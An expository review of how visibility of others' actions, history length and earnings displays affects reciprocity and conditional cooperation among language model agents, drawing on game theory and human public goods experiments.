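# How Visibility of Others' Actions Shapes Reciprocity among Language Model Agents

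## Reciprocity, conditional cooperation and what agents can see

Reciprocity means helping those who help and refusing those who refuse. It is one of the main explanations for why people help each other when acting selfishly would benefit them more. In the last few years, researchers have begun to look for it in language model agents, which are large language models that choose actions over several steps. The studies usually place these agents in a game or a shared task with other agents. Such agents already shop, bargain and write code for different owners, and they will often meet in situations where helping another agent means giving something up.

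Reciprocity depends on information, because an agent cannot return a favour it does not know about or avoid a cheat whose past it does not know. "Visibility" here means the information an agent receives about others: whose actions it sees, how far back, in how much detail, and whether it also sees their earnings and identities. The central question is whether more visibility supports reciprocity, leaves it unchanged or damages it. Simple arithmetic on a few games, which are introduced next, suggests that more visibility can do damage.

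### How a language model plays a game

A program runs the game, and the model only reads and writes text. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) describe how this works in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*. In each round, their software writes every agent a prompt with the rules and the full history of past actions and payoffs. The model answers in words. The software extracts an action from the answer (such as "contribute" or "keep"), calculates the payoffs, adds the round to the history and writes the next prompts.

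An agent "sees" what others did only as text in its prompt, and nothing carries over from one round to the next unless the program puts it there. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prints its prompts in full. In one of them, three agents have played four rounds, and the prompt gives an 80% chance of another round (the continuation probability). It then lists what each player did in rounds 4, 3 and 2, using the neutral labels A0 and A1. Round 1 is missing because the experimenters keep only the last three rounds, so if player 2 cheated in round 1, no agent can now respond to it. The number of past rounds kept in the prompt is called the history length.

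An experimenter can also tell an agent that information is missing. In the trading experiment of *Who Should Know What?* (2026), the prompt's slot for the other agent's private valuations contains either the exact values or the words "NOT PROVIDED" and an instruction not to assume any particular missing value.

Experimenters have unusually tight control over what an agent knows about its partners. A model brings a great deal from its training, but it learns about these particular partners only from the prompt. However, any change in what an agent sees also changes the length and wording of its prompt, so the model may be reacting to the information or to how the prompt is written.

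"Reciprocity" here means a pattern in behaviour in which an agent's next action is linked to what it can see of the past. Huynh and colleagues similarly define a strategy as a rule that maps histories to actions, and they warn against reading genuine intentions into it.

### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version Tewolde and colleagues use, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other's by 2. Each player therefore scores more by defecting, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect.

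The public goods game extends the problem to groups. Each player splits an endowment between a private account and a shared pot, which the game multiplies and divides equally. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, give the standard formula. A player with endowment e who contributes c earns

e − c + ρC

where C is the group's total contribution and ρ is the marginal per-capita return, the amount each player gets back from one unit in the pot. If the game multiplies the pot by r and there are n players, then ρ = r/n. The dilemma exists when r lies between 1 and n. A unit in the pot is then worth more than a unit to the group and less than a unit to the player who gave it.

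In one combination from Baltaji and Varshney's experiments, five players have 10 points each and the return is 0.5, so the pot grows by a factor of 2.5.

| | Total contributed | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five contribute everything | 50 | 25 | – | 125 |
| Four contribute, one free rides | 40 | 20 | 30 | 110 |
| One contributes, four free ride | 10 | 5 | 15 | 65 |
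| Nobody contributes | 0 | – | 10 | 50 |

A free rider is a player who benefits from others' contributions and contributes nothing. The lone free rider in the second row earns 30 points instead of 25, while the group loses 15. Free riding gains a player 5 points whatever the others do, so a purely selfish player in a single round never contributes. Raising the return from 0.3 to 0.7 reduces that gain from 7 points to 3 and increases what each player gets under full cooperation from 15 points to 35. Contribution rates from different studies are hard to compare because the incentive to free ride depends on the return. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) uses ten agents and a return of 0.3, which makes free riding comparatively attractive.

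In the donor game, a donor gives up resources so that a recipient gets a larger benefit, and the recipient makes no decision. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), every agent starts with 10 units, the recipient gets double what the donor gives up, and agents alternate between the two roles for twelve rounds. Gains compound, so average holdings would end at 30,720 units if every donor always gave everything, and would stay at 10 if nobody gave.

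Much ordinary teamwork is not a dilemma of this kind. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a task in which agents hold information that others need and can send copies without giving anything up. An agent gains nothing by withholding information, so self-interest cannot explain a refusal. The experiment is useful as a contrast, but failing to help when helping requires no sacrifice is different from failing to reciprocate.

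### What each kind of cooperation needs to know

An unconditional cooperator helps whatever others do. It needs no information about them at all, and blanking out its history would change nothing.

A conditional cooperator contributes more when others contribute more, and less when they contribute less. In the classic test, *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked people in groups of four to fill in a table showing how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. A conditional cooperator's entries rise with the average, while a free rider enters 0 in all 21 boxes. The participants played only once, so they had no reputation to build. A person can be a perfect conditional cooperator while seeing only the group average, without knowing who gave what or how anyone behaved before.

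Direct reciprocity means responding to a partner according to how that partner treated you before. Its best-known form is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. An agent needs to remember only one past round, provided it can be sure it is facing the same partner. Direct reciprocity is easy with two players but harder in the five-player game, because a contributor who withholds a point in response to a free rider lowers every other player's payoff by half a point, including those of the three other contributors. Even with full individual records, a player can respond only to the whole group unless the rules add a way to target individuals, such as a fine.

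In indirect reciprocity, an agent responds to how its partner treated third parties. The agent's memory of its own dealings does not cover this, so somebody has to supply a record or a report. Vallinder and Hughes schedule their pairs so that no agent ever meets a former partner again, which rules out direct reciprocity and means that agents can reciprocate only by using the record. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* uses a similar design with simulated players, and varies the probability that they observe dealings between others.

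Image scoring, the simplest rule for judging a partner, depends only on whether the partner helped in the past, "regardless of whether their recipient had a positive or negative reputation" (*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*). This record of what the partner did is first-order information, and it can't show whether a refusal was justified. Suppose Ann refused to help Bob. If Bob has always refused everyone, Ann was helping to enforce cooperation, but if Bob has been generous, she is a free rider. Distinguishing the two cases takes higher-order information, which covers who the recipient was and how that recipient had behaved.

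In upstream reciprocity, or paying it forward, someone who has received help becomes more likely to help a third person. In *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity*, people in a chain could each give money to the next person, who received double the amount. Participants in one condition learned what the person behind had just done to them, while those in the other learned what the person ahead had done to the next in line. The choice and its cost were the same in both conditions. Only this one line of information differed, which made the first condition a test of paying it forward and the second a test of reputation.

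Many experiments use self-play, in which all the agents run on the same model. Two copies of an agent that always cooperates will cooperate in every round, and so will two copies of an agent that plays tit-for-tat, so the cooperation rate alone can't distinguish them. A treatment can therefore raise cooperation without changing reciprocity. To test whether an agent's behaviour depends on what it sees, researchers can pair it with a partner that sometimes defects or show it an altered history.

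### The dimensions of visibility

"More visible" can mean at least seven things, and experiments often change several of them together.

| What varies | Less visible | More visible |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions | the current partner's only | everyone's, including strangers' |
| Grain | a group average or total | each player's own choice |
| History length | no past rounds | every round since the start |
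| Results | actions alone | actions and the points they earned |
| Identity | anonymous players | a lasting name or number, or the underlying model |
| Context | the bare act | also its recipient and the recipient's own past |
| Audience | an overseer only | all the other players |

History length is mostly the simplest row. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies it from 0 to 80 rounds in games that can run to 500. But a three-round history does not always contain three facts about one's partner. In Vallinder and Hughes's game, donors see what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the agent who received that gift had given in the round before, and one more link of the same kind. Only one of these three acts is the recipient's own. Vallinder and Hughes chose this as the least information that would still let agents recognise a justified refusal. The models they tried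 informally could not make use of the full record.

In a public goods game with known rules, anyone who sees all the contributions can calculate all the earnings. Listing the points therefore adds no information, though it may still change behaviour by drawing attention to who is ahead. In the trading game of *Who Should Know What?*, the values are private, so disclosing them does give agents new information. That experiment also allows for partial disclosure, in which an agent learns the order in which its partner ranks the goods but not how much more it values one than another. The prompts of Tewolde and colleagues vary several kinds of information at once. The printed history gives only actions when agents face the same partners repeatedly, but when partners change it also gives points, agent numbers and the earlier matches of earlier partners. A difference in behaviour between the two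 conditions could come from any of these.

A partner's identity can mean a lasting label, such as "Agent #10", or the model it runs on. A lasting label lets a player connect one act with the next, and both kinds of reciprocity towards individuals depend on that. Knowing the model doesn't reveal the partner's past, though it may well change what an agent expects.

The last row, audience, matters most for oversight. In Baltaji and Varshney's game, one of the five players is a leader who sees contributions in every condition and can fine the others. The conditions differ in whether the other members also see a shared history of contributions, fines, payments offered to the leader, and whether the leader accepted or rejected those payments. Comparing the conditions measures the effect of showing peers this history while the leader's view stays the same.

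Visibility can also affect an agent's behavior because others can see its own actions. Agents in *CoopEval* learn from their prompts that future partners will see their present actions and may respond to them. This gives even a selfish agent with no interest in anybody's past a reason to behave well. If an experiment makes all records public at once, agents can both respond to others' past actions and act out of concern for their own future, and the two effects are hard to separate.

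### When the same rule helps and harms

Suppose the five players have 10 points each and four of them are conditional cooperators of the strictest kind. Each of the four gives 10 in the first round and then matches the average that the other four players gave in the previous round. The fifth player never gives anything. If the four can see the history, each sees an average of 7.5 after the first round and gives 7.5 in the second. Their contributions keep falling by a quarter each round, to 5.6 in the third and about 3 in the fifth, when each of them earns roughly 13 points. If they had seen nothing and kept giving 10, each would have earned 20 in that round.

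If someone who always gives 10 replaces the free rider and the four matchers start at zero, the same rule and the same visibility raise the matchers' contributions to 2.5, 4.4, 5.8 and then 6.8 points. Hiding the history would have left the four at zero.

The example assumes that players who see nothing carry on as before, but a player who expects to be cheated may stop giving without any evidence. The outcome also depends on the game. In a donor game, a refusal hurts only the free rider, so a visible record need not harm cooperative players, as long as observers can tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. Still, conditional cooperation amplifies whatever behavior the record shows, and a full record of a bad start may be worse than no record. All of this assumes that agents respond to what others did, and experiments need to establish this for language models.

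## What theory says observation can and cannot do

Game theorists usually start with players who care only about their own points. Visible past actions can lead even these players to cooperate under conditions that are easy to state, but none of these conditions rules out a population in which everybody defects.

### Cooperation backed by a threat

The simplest proof uses a strategy called grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for the rest of the game.

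In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Let δ be the continuation probability. Two grim-trigger players who keep cooperating each expect

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

A player who defects now gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later round, which comes to

3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. At the value of 0.8 that Tewolde and colleagues use, cooperating is worth 10 points and defecting 7. At 0.3, cooperating is worth about 2.9 points and defecting about 3.4.

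The threat is credible because a player who expects the other to defect can do no better than defect too. More generally, Manea (2016) explains in *Repeated Games* that if players are patient enough, the threat of a permanent return to the one-round equilibrium deters everyone from deviating. The players must not know which round is the last. If they did, they would defect in that round, which would remove the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

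The same argument works for groups. In the five-player public goods game with a return of 0.5, a contributor earns 25 points a round, while a deviator earns 30 once and 10 from then on. Cooperation needs a continuation probability of at least 1/4, which rises to 7/12 if the return is 0.3. The players do not have to know who deviated, since a fall in the total is enough to trigger the punishment.

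They do have to see something, though. Suppose players learn their points only when the game ends, and a shared record reveals each defection with probability m. Defecting still gains 1 point now, but it costs 1 point in each later round only if the record reveals it. The condition becomes

δ ≥ 1/(1 + m)

If the record shows half of all defections, the continuation probability δ must be at least 2/3 to sustain cooperation. If it shows a quarter, δ must be at least 0.8, and if it shows none, no δ is high enough.

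Players can follow grim trigger by looking only at the last round. If both cooperate only when both cooperated in the last round, a single defection makes both defect in the next round, which makes them defect again in the round after that, and so on. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium even when players see only a limited number of past rounds, as long as that number is large enough for the game.

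However, the theorem shows only that cooperation *can* be an equilibrium. Suppose every player always defects, whatever the record contains. A player who cooperates in such a population loses a point and changes nobody's behaviour, so defecting remains the best reply. Making the record longer or more accurate does not help, because nobody acts on it. Observation therefore makes cooperation possible among selfish players, but whether they cooperate depends on their expectations about one another.

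### Records that are wrong, and records that differ

Grim trigger works badly when mistakes occur. Suppose both players see the same record, and in 5% of rounds it shows a defection that never happened. In a game that lasts 100 rounds on average, two grim-trigger players would each score about 117 points on average. They would score 200 with an accurate record and 100 if they always defected, so a small error rate eliminates most of the gain from cooperating. The loss is much smaller in short games.

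The usual remedy is to forgive some defections. In an endlessly repeated game, a player can always return cooperation and also forgive a share of defections without inviting exploitation. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) puts the limit on that share at 1 − c/b, where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the other player. In the game above, c is 1 and b is 2, so a player can forgive up to half of defections.

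The problem is harder when each player has a separate, imperfect view of what happened, which economists call private monitoring. Suppose Ann and Bob both use grim trigger, and after the first round Ann's record shows that Bob defected. If Ann believes that Bob follows the strategy, she should conclude that her record is probably wrong. Bob's own record probably shows that she cooperated and he is about to cooperate again, so she does better to ignore her record than to start a conflict by punishing him. But if players ignore records of defection, the threat of punishment no longer deters it.

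Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, traces the difficulty of sustaining cooperation under private monitoring to the players' lack of common information, but also reports that theorists had by then found ways to sustain it in some classes of these games. For language model agents, whether monitoring is public or private depends on how the experimenter builds the prompts. Monitoring is public if all agents receive the same log, and closer to private if they keep their own notes or read separate summaries, even if every note describes the same events.

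### Image scoring

When partners change every round, players have little reason to fear retaliation from their current partner, so cooperation has to rely on what strangers know about them. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, modelled this with a donor game. Every player starts with a score of 0, gains a point for helping and loses a point for refusing. A player's strategy is a threshold k, and the player helps anyone whose score is at least k.

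In one simulation, 100 players had about 2.5 interactions each per generation, and players with more points left more offspring. A player who helped lost 0.1 points, and the recipient gained 1. After 166 generations, every player used a threshold of 0, meaning they helped strangers with no history and refused anyone with a negative score. Players almost never met the same partner twice, so direct reciprocity could not explain the result.

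A simpler version of the model shows how much observation this requires. Let a player's reputation depend only on that player's last decision as a donor, and let each donor know the recipient's reputation with probability q. Donors help if they know nothing bad. Someone who refuses to help saves c. Until that player is next a donor, every potential helper refuses with probability q. If players are equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, they expect to be a recipient once, on average, before they are next a donor. The refusal therefore costs them qb in a long game, and helping pays only if

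q > c/b

If a donor gives up 1 for a recipient to gain 2, donors must know more than half of the reputations they need. This threshold, c/b, is also the minimum continuation probability under grim trigger. In both cases a player gives up c now to avoid losing b later, and the probability is the chance that refusing to help would lead to that loss.

The requirement is stricter in shorter games. Nowak and Sigmund show that the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With the same cost and benefit, this threshold is 3 rounds when donors know every reputation, 4.3 when they know 80% and 11 when they know 60%. Even with full knowledge, in a game of five rounds on average, players who discriminate by reputation beat defectors only if they make up more than three quarters of the population.

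The information problem is worse in larger groups. When about ten randomly chosen players saw each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. A record that every agent can read would remove this limit, which is one reason to expect reputation to support more cooperation among software agents than among people who rely on what they happen to see.

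### Why the score punishes the wrong people

Image scoring has a flaw that more observation can't fix. Refusing to help a known free rider saves a donor c, but it also lowers the donor's own score, which loses the donor qb. So when q > c/b, the same condition that makes a good reputation worth having, a selfish donor does better by helping free riders too. Selfish donors then have no reason to punish free riders, and image scoring depends on that punishment.

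Nowak and Sigmund noticed that refusing to help harms the refuser in this way, and their longer simulations cycled. Players who discriminated displaced defectors. Unconditional helpers then spread by chance, because they do as well as discriminators when there is nobody to refuse. Once these helpers were common, defectors could free ride on them and return.

Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, state the problem as an inequality. Helping is the best choice when

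(increase in the chance of a good reputation from helping) × (long-run value of a good reputation) > c

Under image scoring, helping improves a donor's reputation by the same amount whoever the recipient is. The left side of the inequality is therefore the same for all recipients, so it cannot exceed c for good ones and fall below c for bad ones. At best it equals c, which observers can achieve by forgiving refusals with the right probability (one half if b is 2, c is 1 and there are no errors). Donors are then indifferent between helping and refusing, so they have no positive reason to discriminate. The inequality also applies to universal defection, where a good reputation has no value because nobody rewards it.

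The solution is to judge a refusal by the recipient's reputation. Under a standing rule, a donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad, while a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. Observers therefore need higher-order information, which includes the recipient's reputation and, under some rules, the donor's previous reputation.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched all the rules of this kind that sort people into good and bad, and found eight that keep cooperation close to complete and resist every rare alternative when errors are rare. Researchers call them the "leading eight". They agree on most cases:

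| Donor and recipient | What the donor should do | Donor's reputation after helping | Donor's reputation after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good donor, good recipient | help | good | bad |
| Bad donor, good recipient | help | good | bad |
| Good donor, bad recipient | refuse | rules differ | good |
| Bad donor, bad recipient | rules differ | rules differ | rules differ |

The rules leave three reputations open, and each can be good or bad, which gives the eight combinations. The second row lets a player with a bad reputation regain a good one. Under stern judging, one of the eight, helping good people and refusing bad ones earns a good reputation, and doing the opposite earns a bad one (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006, *Stern-Judging*).

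Even under these rules, errors raise the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation requires. Suppose observers assign the wrong reputation 10% of the time, donors who mean to help fail 10% of the time, and observers mistake 10% of refusals for help. The formula in Glynatsi and colleagues' 2025 paper then implies that stern judging sustains cooperation only if the benefit is at least 1.54 times the cost. If all three rates are 20%, the benefit must be at least 2.6 times the cost, which rules out the game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1.

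Groups are harder to judge than single recipients. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the search to three-player public goods games and found 128 rules that performed especially well. They summarise the shared pattern as "all good, help; one bad, halt", meaning that a good player contributes if both others are good and withholds if exactly one is bad. Players therefore need to know each individual's reputation, and a group total is not enough. Under 12 of the 128 rules, cooperation lasts only if enough players start with good reputations. Otherwise, the population falls into near-universal defection and stays there.

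### When observers disagree

The results on the leading eight assume that everyone shares one opinion of each player. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this to a central authority that notes everyone's behaviour and assigns reputations.

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) dropped that assumption. In its main simulations, each player saw 90% of interactions, misread 5% of what they saw, and kept a private list of who was good. A single mistake can lead to growing disagreement between these lists. Suppose Carol misreads Bob's help as a refusal and marks him as bad. Following the rule, she refuses to help him when they next meet. The others think Bob is good, so they mark Carol as bad and begin refusing her. Anyone who still thinks Carol is good sees these refusals as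 unjustified.

Hilbe and colleagues let each of the eight rules compete with unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection in populations of 50, with the benefit of helping set at five times its cost. Players tended to copy those who earned more. Four of the rules were in use less than 1% of the time. One of these was stern judging, which is among the best rules when opinions are shared, but here its followers ended up assigning reputations more or less at random. A fifth rule was in use half the time, but its followers judged everyone bad and never helped. Only "consistent standing" did well. It was in use 89% of the time, though even then cooperation rarely rose above 65%.

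There are at least two ways to limit the damage. One is to make opinions public, through gossip or institutions that broadcast reputations. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* describes this as the setting in which cooperation thrives. Another is to give people a range of scores instead of rating them simply as good or bad. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) did this in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, so one misread action rarely moved a player across the threshold between good and bad. Four of the eight rules then kept cooperation well above 75%, even with 10% of observations wrong.

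Agents that read the same log will not necessarily form the same opinions. Hilbe and colleagues point out that people on online platforms can see the same information and still weigh it differently. Agents that run on different models might do the same. If so, publishing a verdict would support cooperation better than publishing the raw record, but a wrong verdict would mislead every agent in the same way.

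### How visible contributions decline

The players so far calculate their long-run interest, or descend from players who did well. Conditional cooperators may do neither and simply respond to what they see. Most real ones are probably imperfect, in the sense that they give somewhat less than they observe. Suppose each of five players contributes 80% of the average from the previous round:

10, 8, 6.4, 5.1, 4.1, …

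By round 10 each player gives 1.3 points. With a return of 0.5, earnings fall from 25 points a round to 12. The group contains no free rider, and each player only wants to give a little less than the rest. (Repeated public goods experiments with people often show a decline too, as the next section describes.)

Steady contributors can still lead such players to give more, as they did the strict matchers in the earlier example, but only part of the way. If two of the five players always give 10 and the other three start at zero, those three level off near 6.2.

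An experimenter can also change the outcome by choosing what to show. Suppose one player always gives 10 and the other four start at 10, then give 80% of the average they are shown. The table lists how much each of these four gives under three displays.

| Contributions on display | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 | 8 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
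| The highest only | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The lowest only | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.3 |

Showing only the highest contributor stops the decline in contributions, and everyone earns more, including the steady contributor, who gets 21 points in round 10 instead of 14. This works only if players give different amounts and treat the displayed contribution as typical of the group. A player who gives 8, earns 23 and knows the rules can work out that the pot held 42 points, so the average contribution was 8.4, not the 10 on display. Once players match the average instead, contributions start falling again. An experiment that tests selective display therefore has to control what players can infer from their own earnings.

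### What a longer memory adds

Grim trigger can work with one remembered round, so the main benefit of a longer memory is a wider choice of responses. Glynatsi and colleagues (2024) found that "partner" strategies, which never defect first and leave the other player nothing to gain by defecting, exist for every memory length. To use a partner strategy, a player who counts the other's defections over the last n rounds must lower its probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb) for each one.

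If b is 2 and c is 1, a player who remembers one round can cooperate at most half the time after a defection. A player who remembers ten rounds can cooperate 95% of the time after a single defection, because the defection stays in memory for ten rounds and slightly lowers the defector's expected payoff in each. The total penalty is similar but much less abrupt, so an accidental defection is less likely to set off repeated retaliation.

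Some lenient strategies can be exploited even with a longer memory. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row. An opponent who alternates between cooperating and defecting therefore never triggers a defection, and averages 2.5 points a round, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation. The 2024 paper's conditions for two remembered rounds require a player to cooperate at most 75% of the time, on average, after one cooperation and one defection, but tit-for-two-tats always cooperates in that case.

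In evolutionary simulations with memories of one to three rounds, longer memory tended to increase cooperation, most clearly when players used the exact order of moves. Hilbe, Martinez and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, similarly found that successful strategies depend on the context of past cooperation as well as its amount. IST Austria's *Evolution of cooperation through longer memory* reports that extra memory did not raise cooperation when players remembered only how often others had cooperated. So a summary such as "cooperated in 7 of the last 10 rounds" may leave out the order and context that make the history useful.

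These results concern which strategies can emerge and survive over many generations of evolution. They do not imply that a given agent will cooperate more when its prompt gets longer. Later experiments on history length test whether it does.

### Three kinds of agent, three predictions

The theory leads to different predictions depending on how an agent uses what it sees.

| Change to the experiment | Agent that optimises its own points | Agent that imitates what others do | Agent that ignores the record |
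|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation probability falls below the threshold | stops cooperating | no change | no change |
| History shows defection in place of cooperation | changes only if the history predicts how others will respond | cooperates less | no change |
| Others can no longer see the agent's actions | stops cooperating | no change | no change |

An optimising agent above the threshold may still defect, because universal defection remains an equilibrium. Both high and low cooperation in a long game with full records are therefore consistent with optimising. An optimiser will defect against a partner it recognises as an unconditional cooperator, while an imitator will keep cooperating with that partner.

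Imitation can also mean copying whoever earns the most. In a public goods game, the free rider always has the highest score in the round, so an agent that copies the top earner should contribute less once it can see the scores, even when most of the group contributes. Seeing the scores gives an agent that copies the average contribution no such reason to contribute less.

An experimenter can separate optimisers from imitators by keeping a fully cooperative history in the prompt and announcing that the next round is the last. An optimiser will defect, an imitator will copy the others and cooperate, and an agent that ignores the record will act as it did before, unless the announcement affects it.

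## Human experiments on conditional cooperation and reputation

In experimental games, most people give more when others give more, but researchers disagree about why. Some think participants care about fairness and want to do their share if others do theirs. Others think many participants only want to earn as much as possible and have misunderstood the game. The disagreement matters for visibility because people who care about fairness should react to seeing what others contribute, while people who have misunderstood the game should react to seeing their own earnings.

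### The strategy method

In an ordinary public goods game, a player's contribution is hard to interpret because it depends on what the player expects others to give. Someone who gives nothing may be a free rider, or a conditional cooperator who thinks nobody else will give. The contribution table described in the introduction avoids this problem because players state how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. Economists call this the strategy method.

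Fischbacher and colleagues tested 44 students in Zurich, in 11 groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and the marginal per-capita return was 0.4, so contributing a token cost the giver 0.6 tokens and was worth 1.6 to the group. Students first chose a single unconditional contribution and then filled in the table. One randomly chosen member of each group then contributed according to the table, while the other three gave their unconditional amounts. If those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, the fourth gave whatever he or she had entered for an average of 6. An entry above 0 could therefore cost that student real money and could not increase his or her earnings.

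*Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) used the same table with 140 students and found similar shares of each type.

| Type | Entries in the table | Fischbacher and colleagues | Fischbacher and Gächter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | rise with the others' average | 50% | 55% |
| Free rider | 0 in every box | 30% | 23% |
| Hump-shaped | rise up to a point, then fall | 14% | 12% |
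| Other | no clear pattern, or a fixed amount | 7% | 10% |

Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the average contribution they were responding to. In the 2001 experiment, only four of the 22 matched it exactly, and 12% of the entries by conditional cooperators were above it. Their unconditional contributions averaged 8.4 tokens, compared with 2.0 for free riders.

Conditional cooperation has replicated well. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, reviewed 17 replications covering more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people gave a fixed positive amount regardless of what others did. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports that the average share of conditional cooperators in their review was 62%.

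These shares depend partly on how the types are defined. Thöni and Volk refined the original criteria because the replications had not applied them consistently. The label "conditional cooperator" also covers a wide range of behaviour, from matching others' contributions exactly to giving half as much.

### Why contributions fall over time

When people play a public goods game repeatedly, their contributions usually start at a moderate level and then fall. To find out why, Fischbacher and Gächter had the same 140 students fill in the table and play ten rounds of the game, with new random groups each round. After every round, players saw their group's total contribution. They also predicted what the others would give, and earned a little extra for accurate predictions.

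Contributions fell in all six sessions. The fitted trend goes from about 7.7 tokens in the first round to 2.0 in the tenth. Expectations fell too, but they moved slowly. On average, a player's expectation for the next round was

0.42 × (what the others just gave) + 0.57 × (the previous expectation) + 0.12

A player who expected 10 tokens and saw an average of 6 would therefore expect about 8.3 in the next round.

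In the repeated game, players gave an amount between their table entry and what they expected others to give. For example, the estimates imply that a player who expected the others to give 8 tokens, and whose table entry for 8 was 4, would give about 6.0 tokens in the first five rounds and 5.3 in the last five. So people gave more than their tables predicted, but the gap shrank as the game went on. They may have given more at first to encourage others, even though their groups kept changing.

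Fischbacher and Gächter used simulations to separate the causes of the decline in contributions. When simulated players matched their expectations exactly and updated them as the students did, contributions stayed at the initial 8 tokens, so growing pessimism alone did not cause the decline. When they instead responded to their expectations as the students had, contributions closely followed the observed decline. Giving every player the same average table made little difference until the last few rounds, so the decline does not require free riders, though they may speed it up.

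The average table, whose entries are roughly 0.96 + 0.43 × the others' average contribution, shows how strong this effect is. If everyone followed it and expected others to contribute as much as in the last round, contributions would fall from 8 tokens to 4.4, 2.8 and 2.1 in the next three rounds, and level off near 1.7. The actual decline was slower, mainly because people took time to lower their expectations.

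This explanation works better for groups than for individuals. The correlation between a person's average table entry and average contribution in the ten rounds was only 0.40. But the experiment shows that contributions can collapse even when players see only the group total and don't know who gave what, or whether there are any free riders.

### Showing contributions and showing earnings

If disappointment with others causes the decline, hiding their contributions should slow it. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) tested this with 616 participants in Lausanne. It used the same endowment, group size and return as the Zurich experiments, but kept each group together for nine rounds. Groups differed only in the feedback they received after each round.

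| Feedback after each round | Groups | Change in contributions per round (percentage points of endowment) | Groups with a significant downward trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | about −1.0 | 24% |
| Contributions in the group | 53 | −1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | −3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | about −3.4 | 65% |

Over time, players who saw only their own earnings went from contributing 49% of their endowment to 18%, while those who saw only contributions went from 47% to 29%. Showing earnings instead of contributions made the decline much steeper.

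The most informative comparison is between groups that saw only contributions and groups that also saw earnings. Showing earnings made contributions decline faster, by about 1.5 percentage points per round, even though earnings contain no new information for a player who understands the rules. Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that participants were learning from their earnings that contributing was unprofitable.

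Displayed earnings might also make unfairness more obvious. Suppose a player starts with 20 tokens and gives 10, while the other three players give 4 each. The player ends with 18.8 tokens. After seeing this, a confused player could learn that contributing loses tokens, or a conditional cooperator could be annoyed that the others gave less. The experiment does not fully separate these reactions.

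Burton-Chellew and Guérin also describe the effect of seeing contributions as small or negligible, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Contributions fell 0.9 percentage points per round faster in groups that saw each other's contributions than in groups that saw nothing, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 points slower to 2.2 points faster. A difference of 0.9 points per round would add up to about 7 points by the ninth round, and the experiment had only 21 groups without feedback. Conditional cooperation can also move groups in opposite directions, which would not show up in an average. Contributions ended higher than they began in 17% of the groups that saw only contributions, compared with one of the 40 groups that saw only earnings.

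In 2018, players who received feedback on contributions saw what each group member gave, while in 2019 they saw only the group average. Analyzing each year separately led to the same conclusion about earnings, and the effects of feedback on the decline did not differ significantly between years. This comparison gives no sign that anonymous individual records prevent the decline, but it is weak evidence because the two displays were used in different years with slightly different participants.

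Showing other people's earnings can reduce cooperation further because it changes who looks successful. Suppose four players with 20 tokens each contribute 20, 10, 10 and 0. If each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to every player, they earn 16, 26, 26 and 36. The most generous player ranks first by contributions but last by earnings, where the free rider ranks first.

Punishment often sustains cooperation, but Nikiforakis (2010), in *Feedback, punishment and cooperation in public good experiments*, found that its success depended on what players saw when they decided whom to punish. Groups that saw their peers' earnings cooperated significantly less, and used their resources less efficiently, than groups that saw their peers' contributions, even though the incentives were identical. Nikiforakis suggests that the display influenced the standard of contribution that each group settled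 on.

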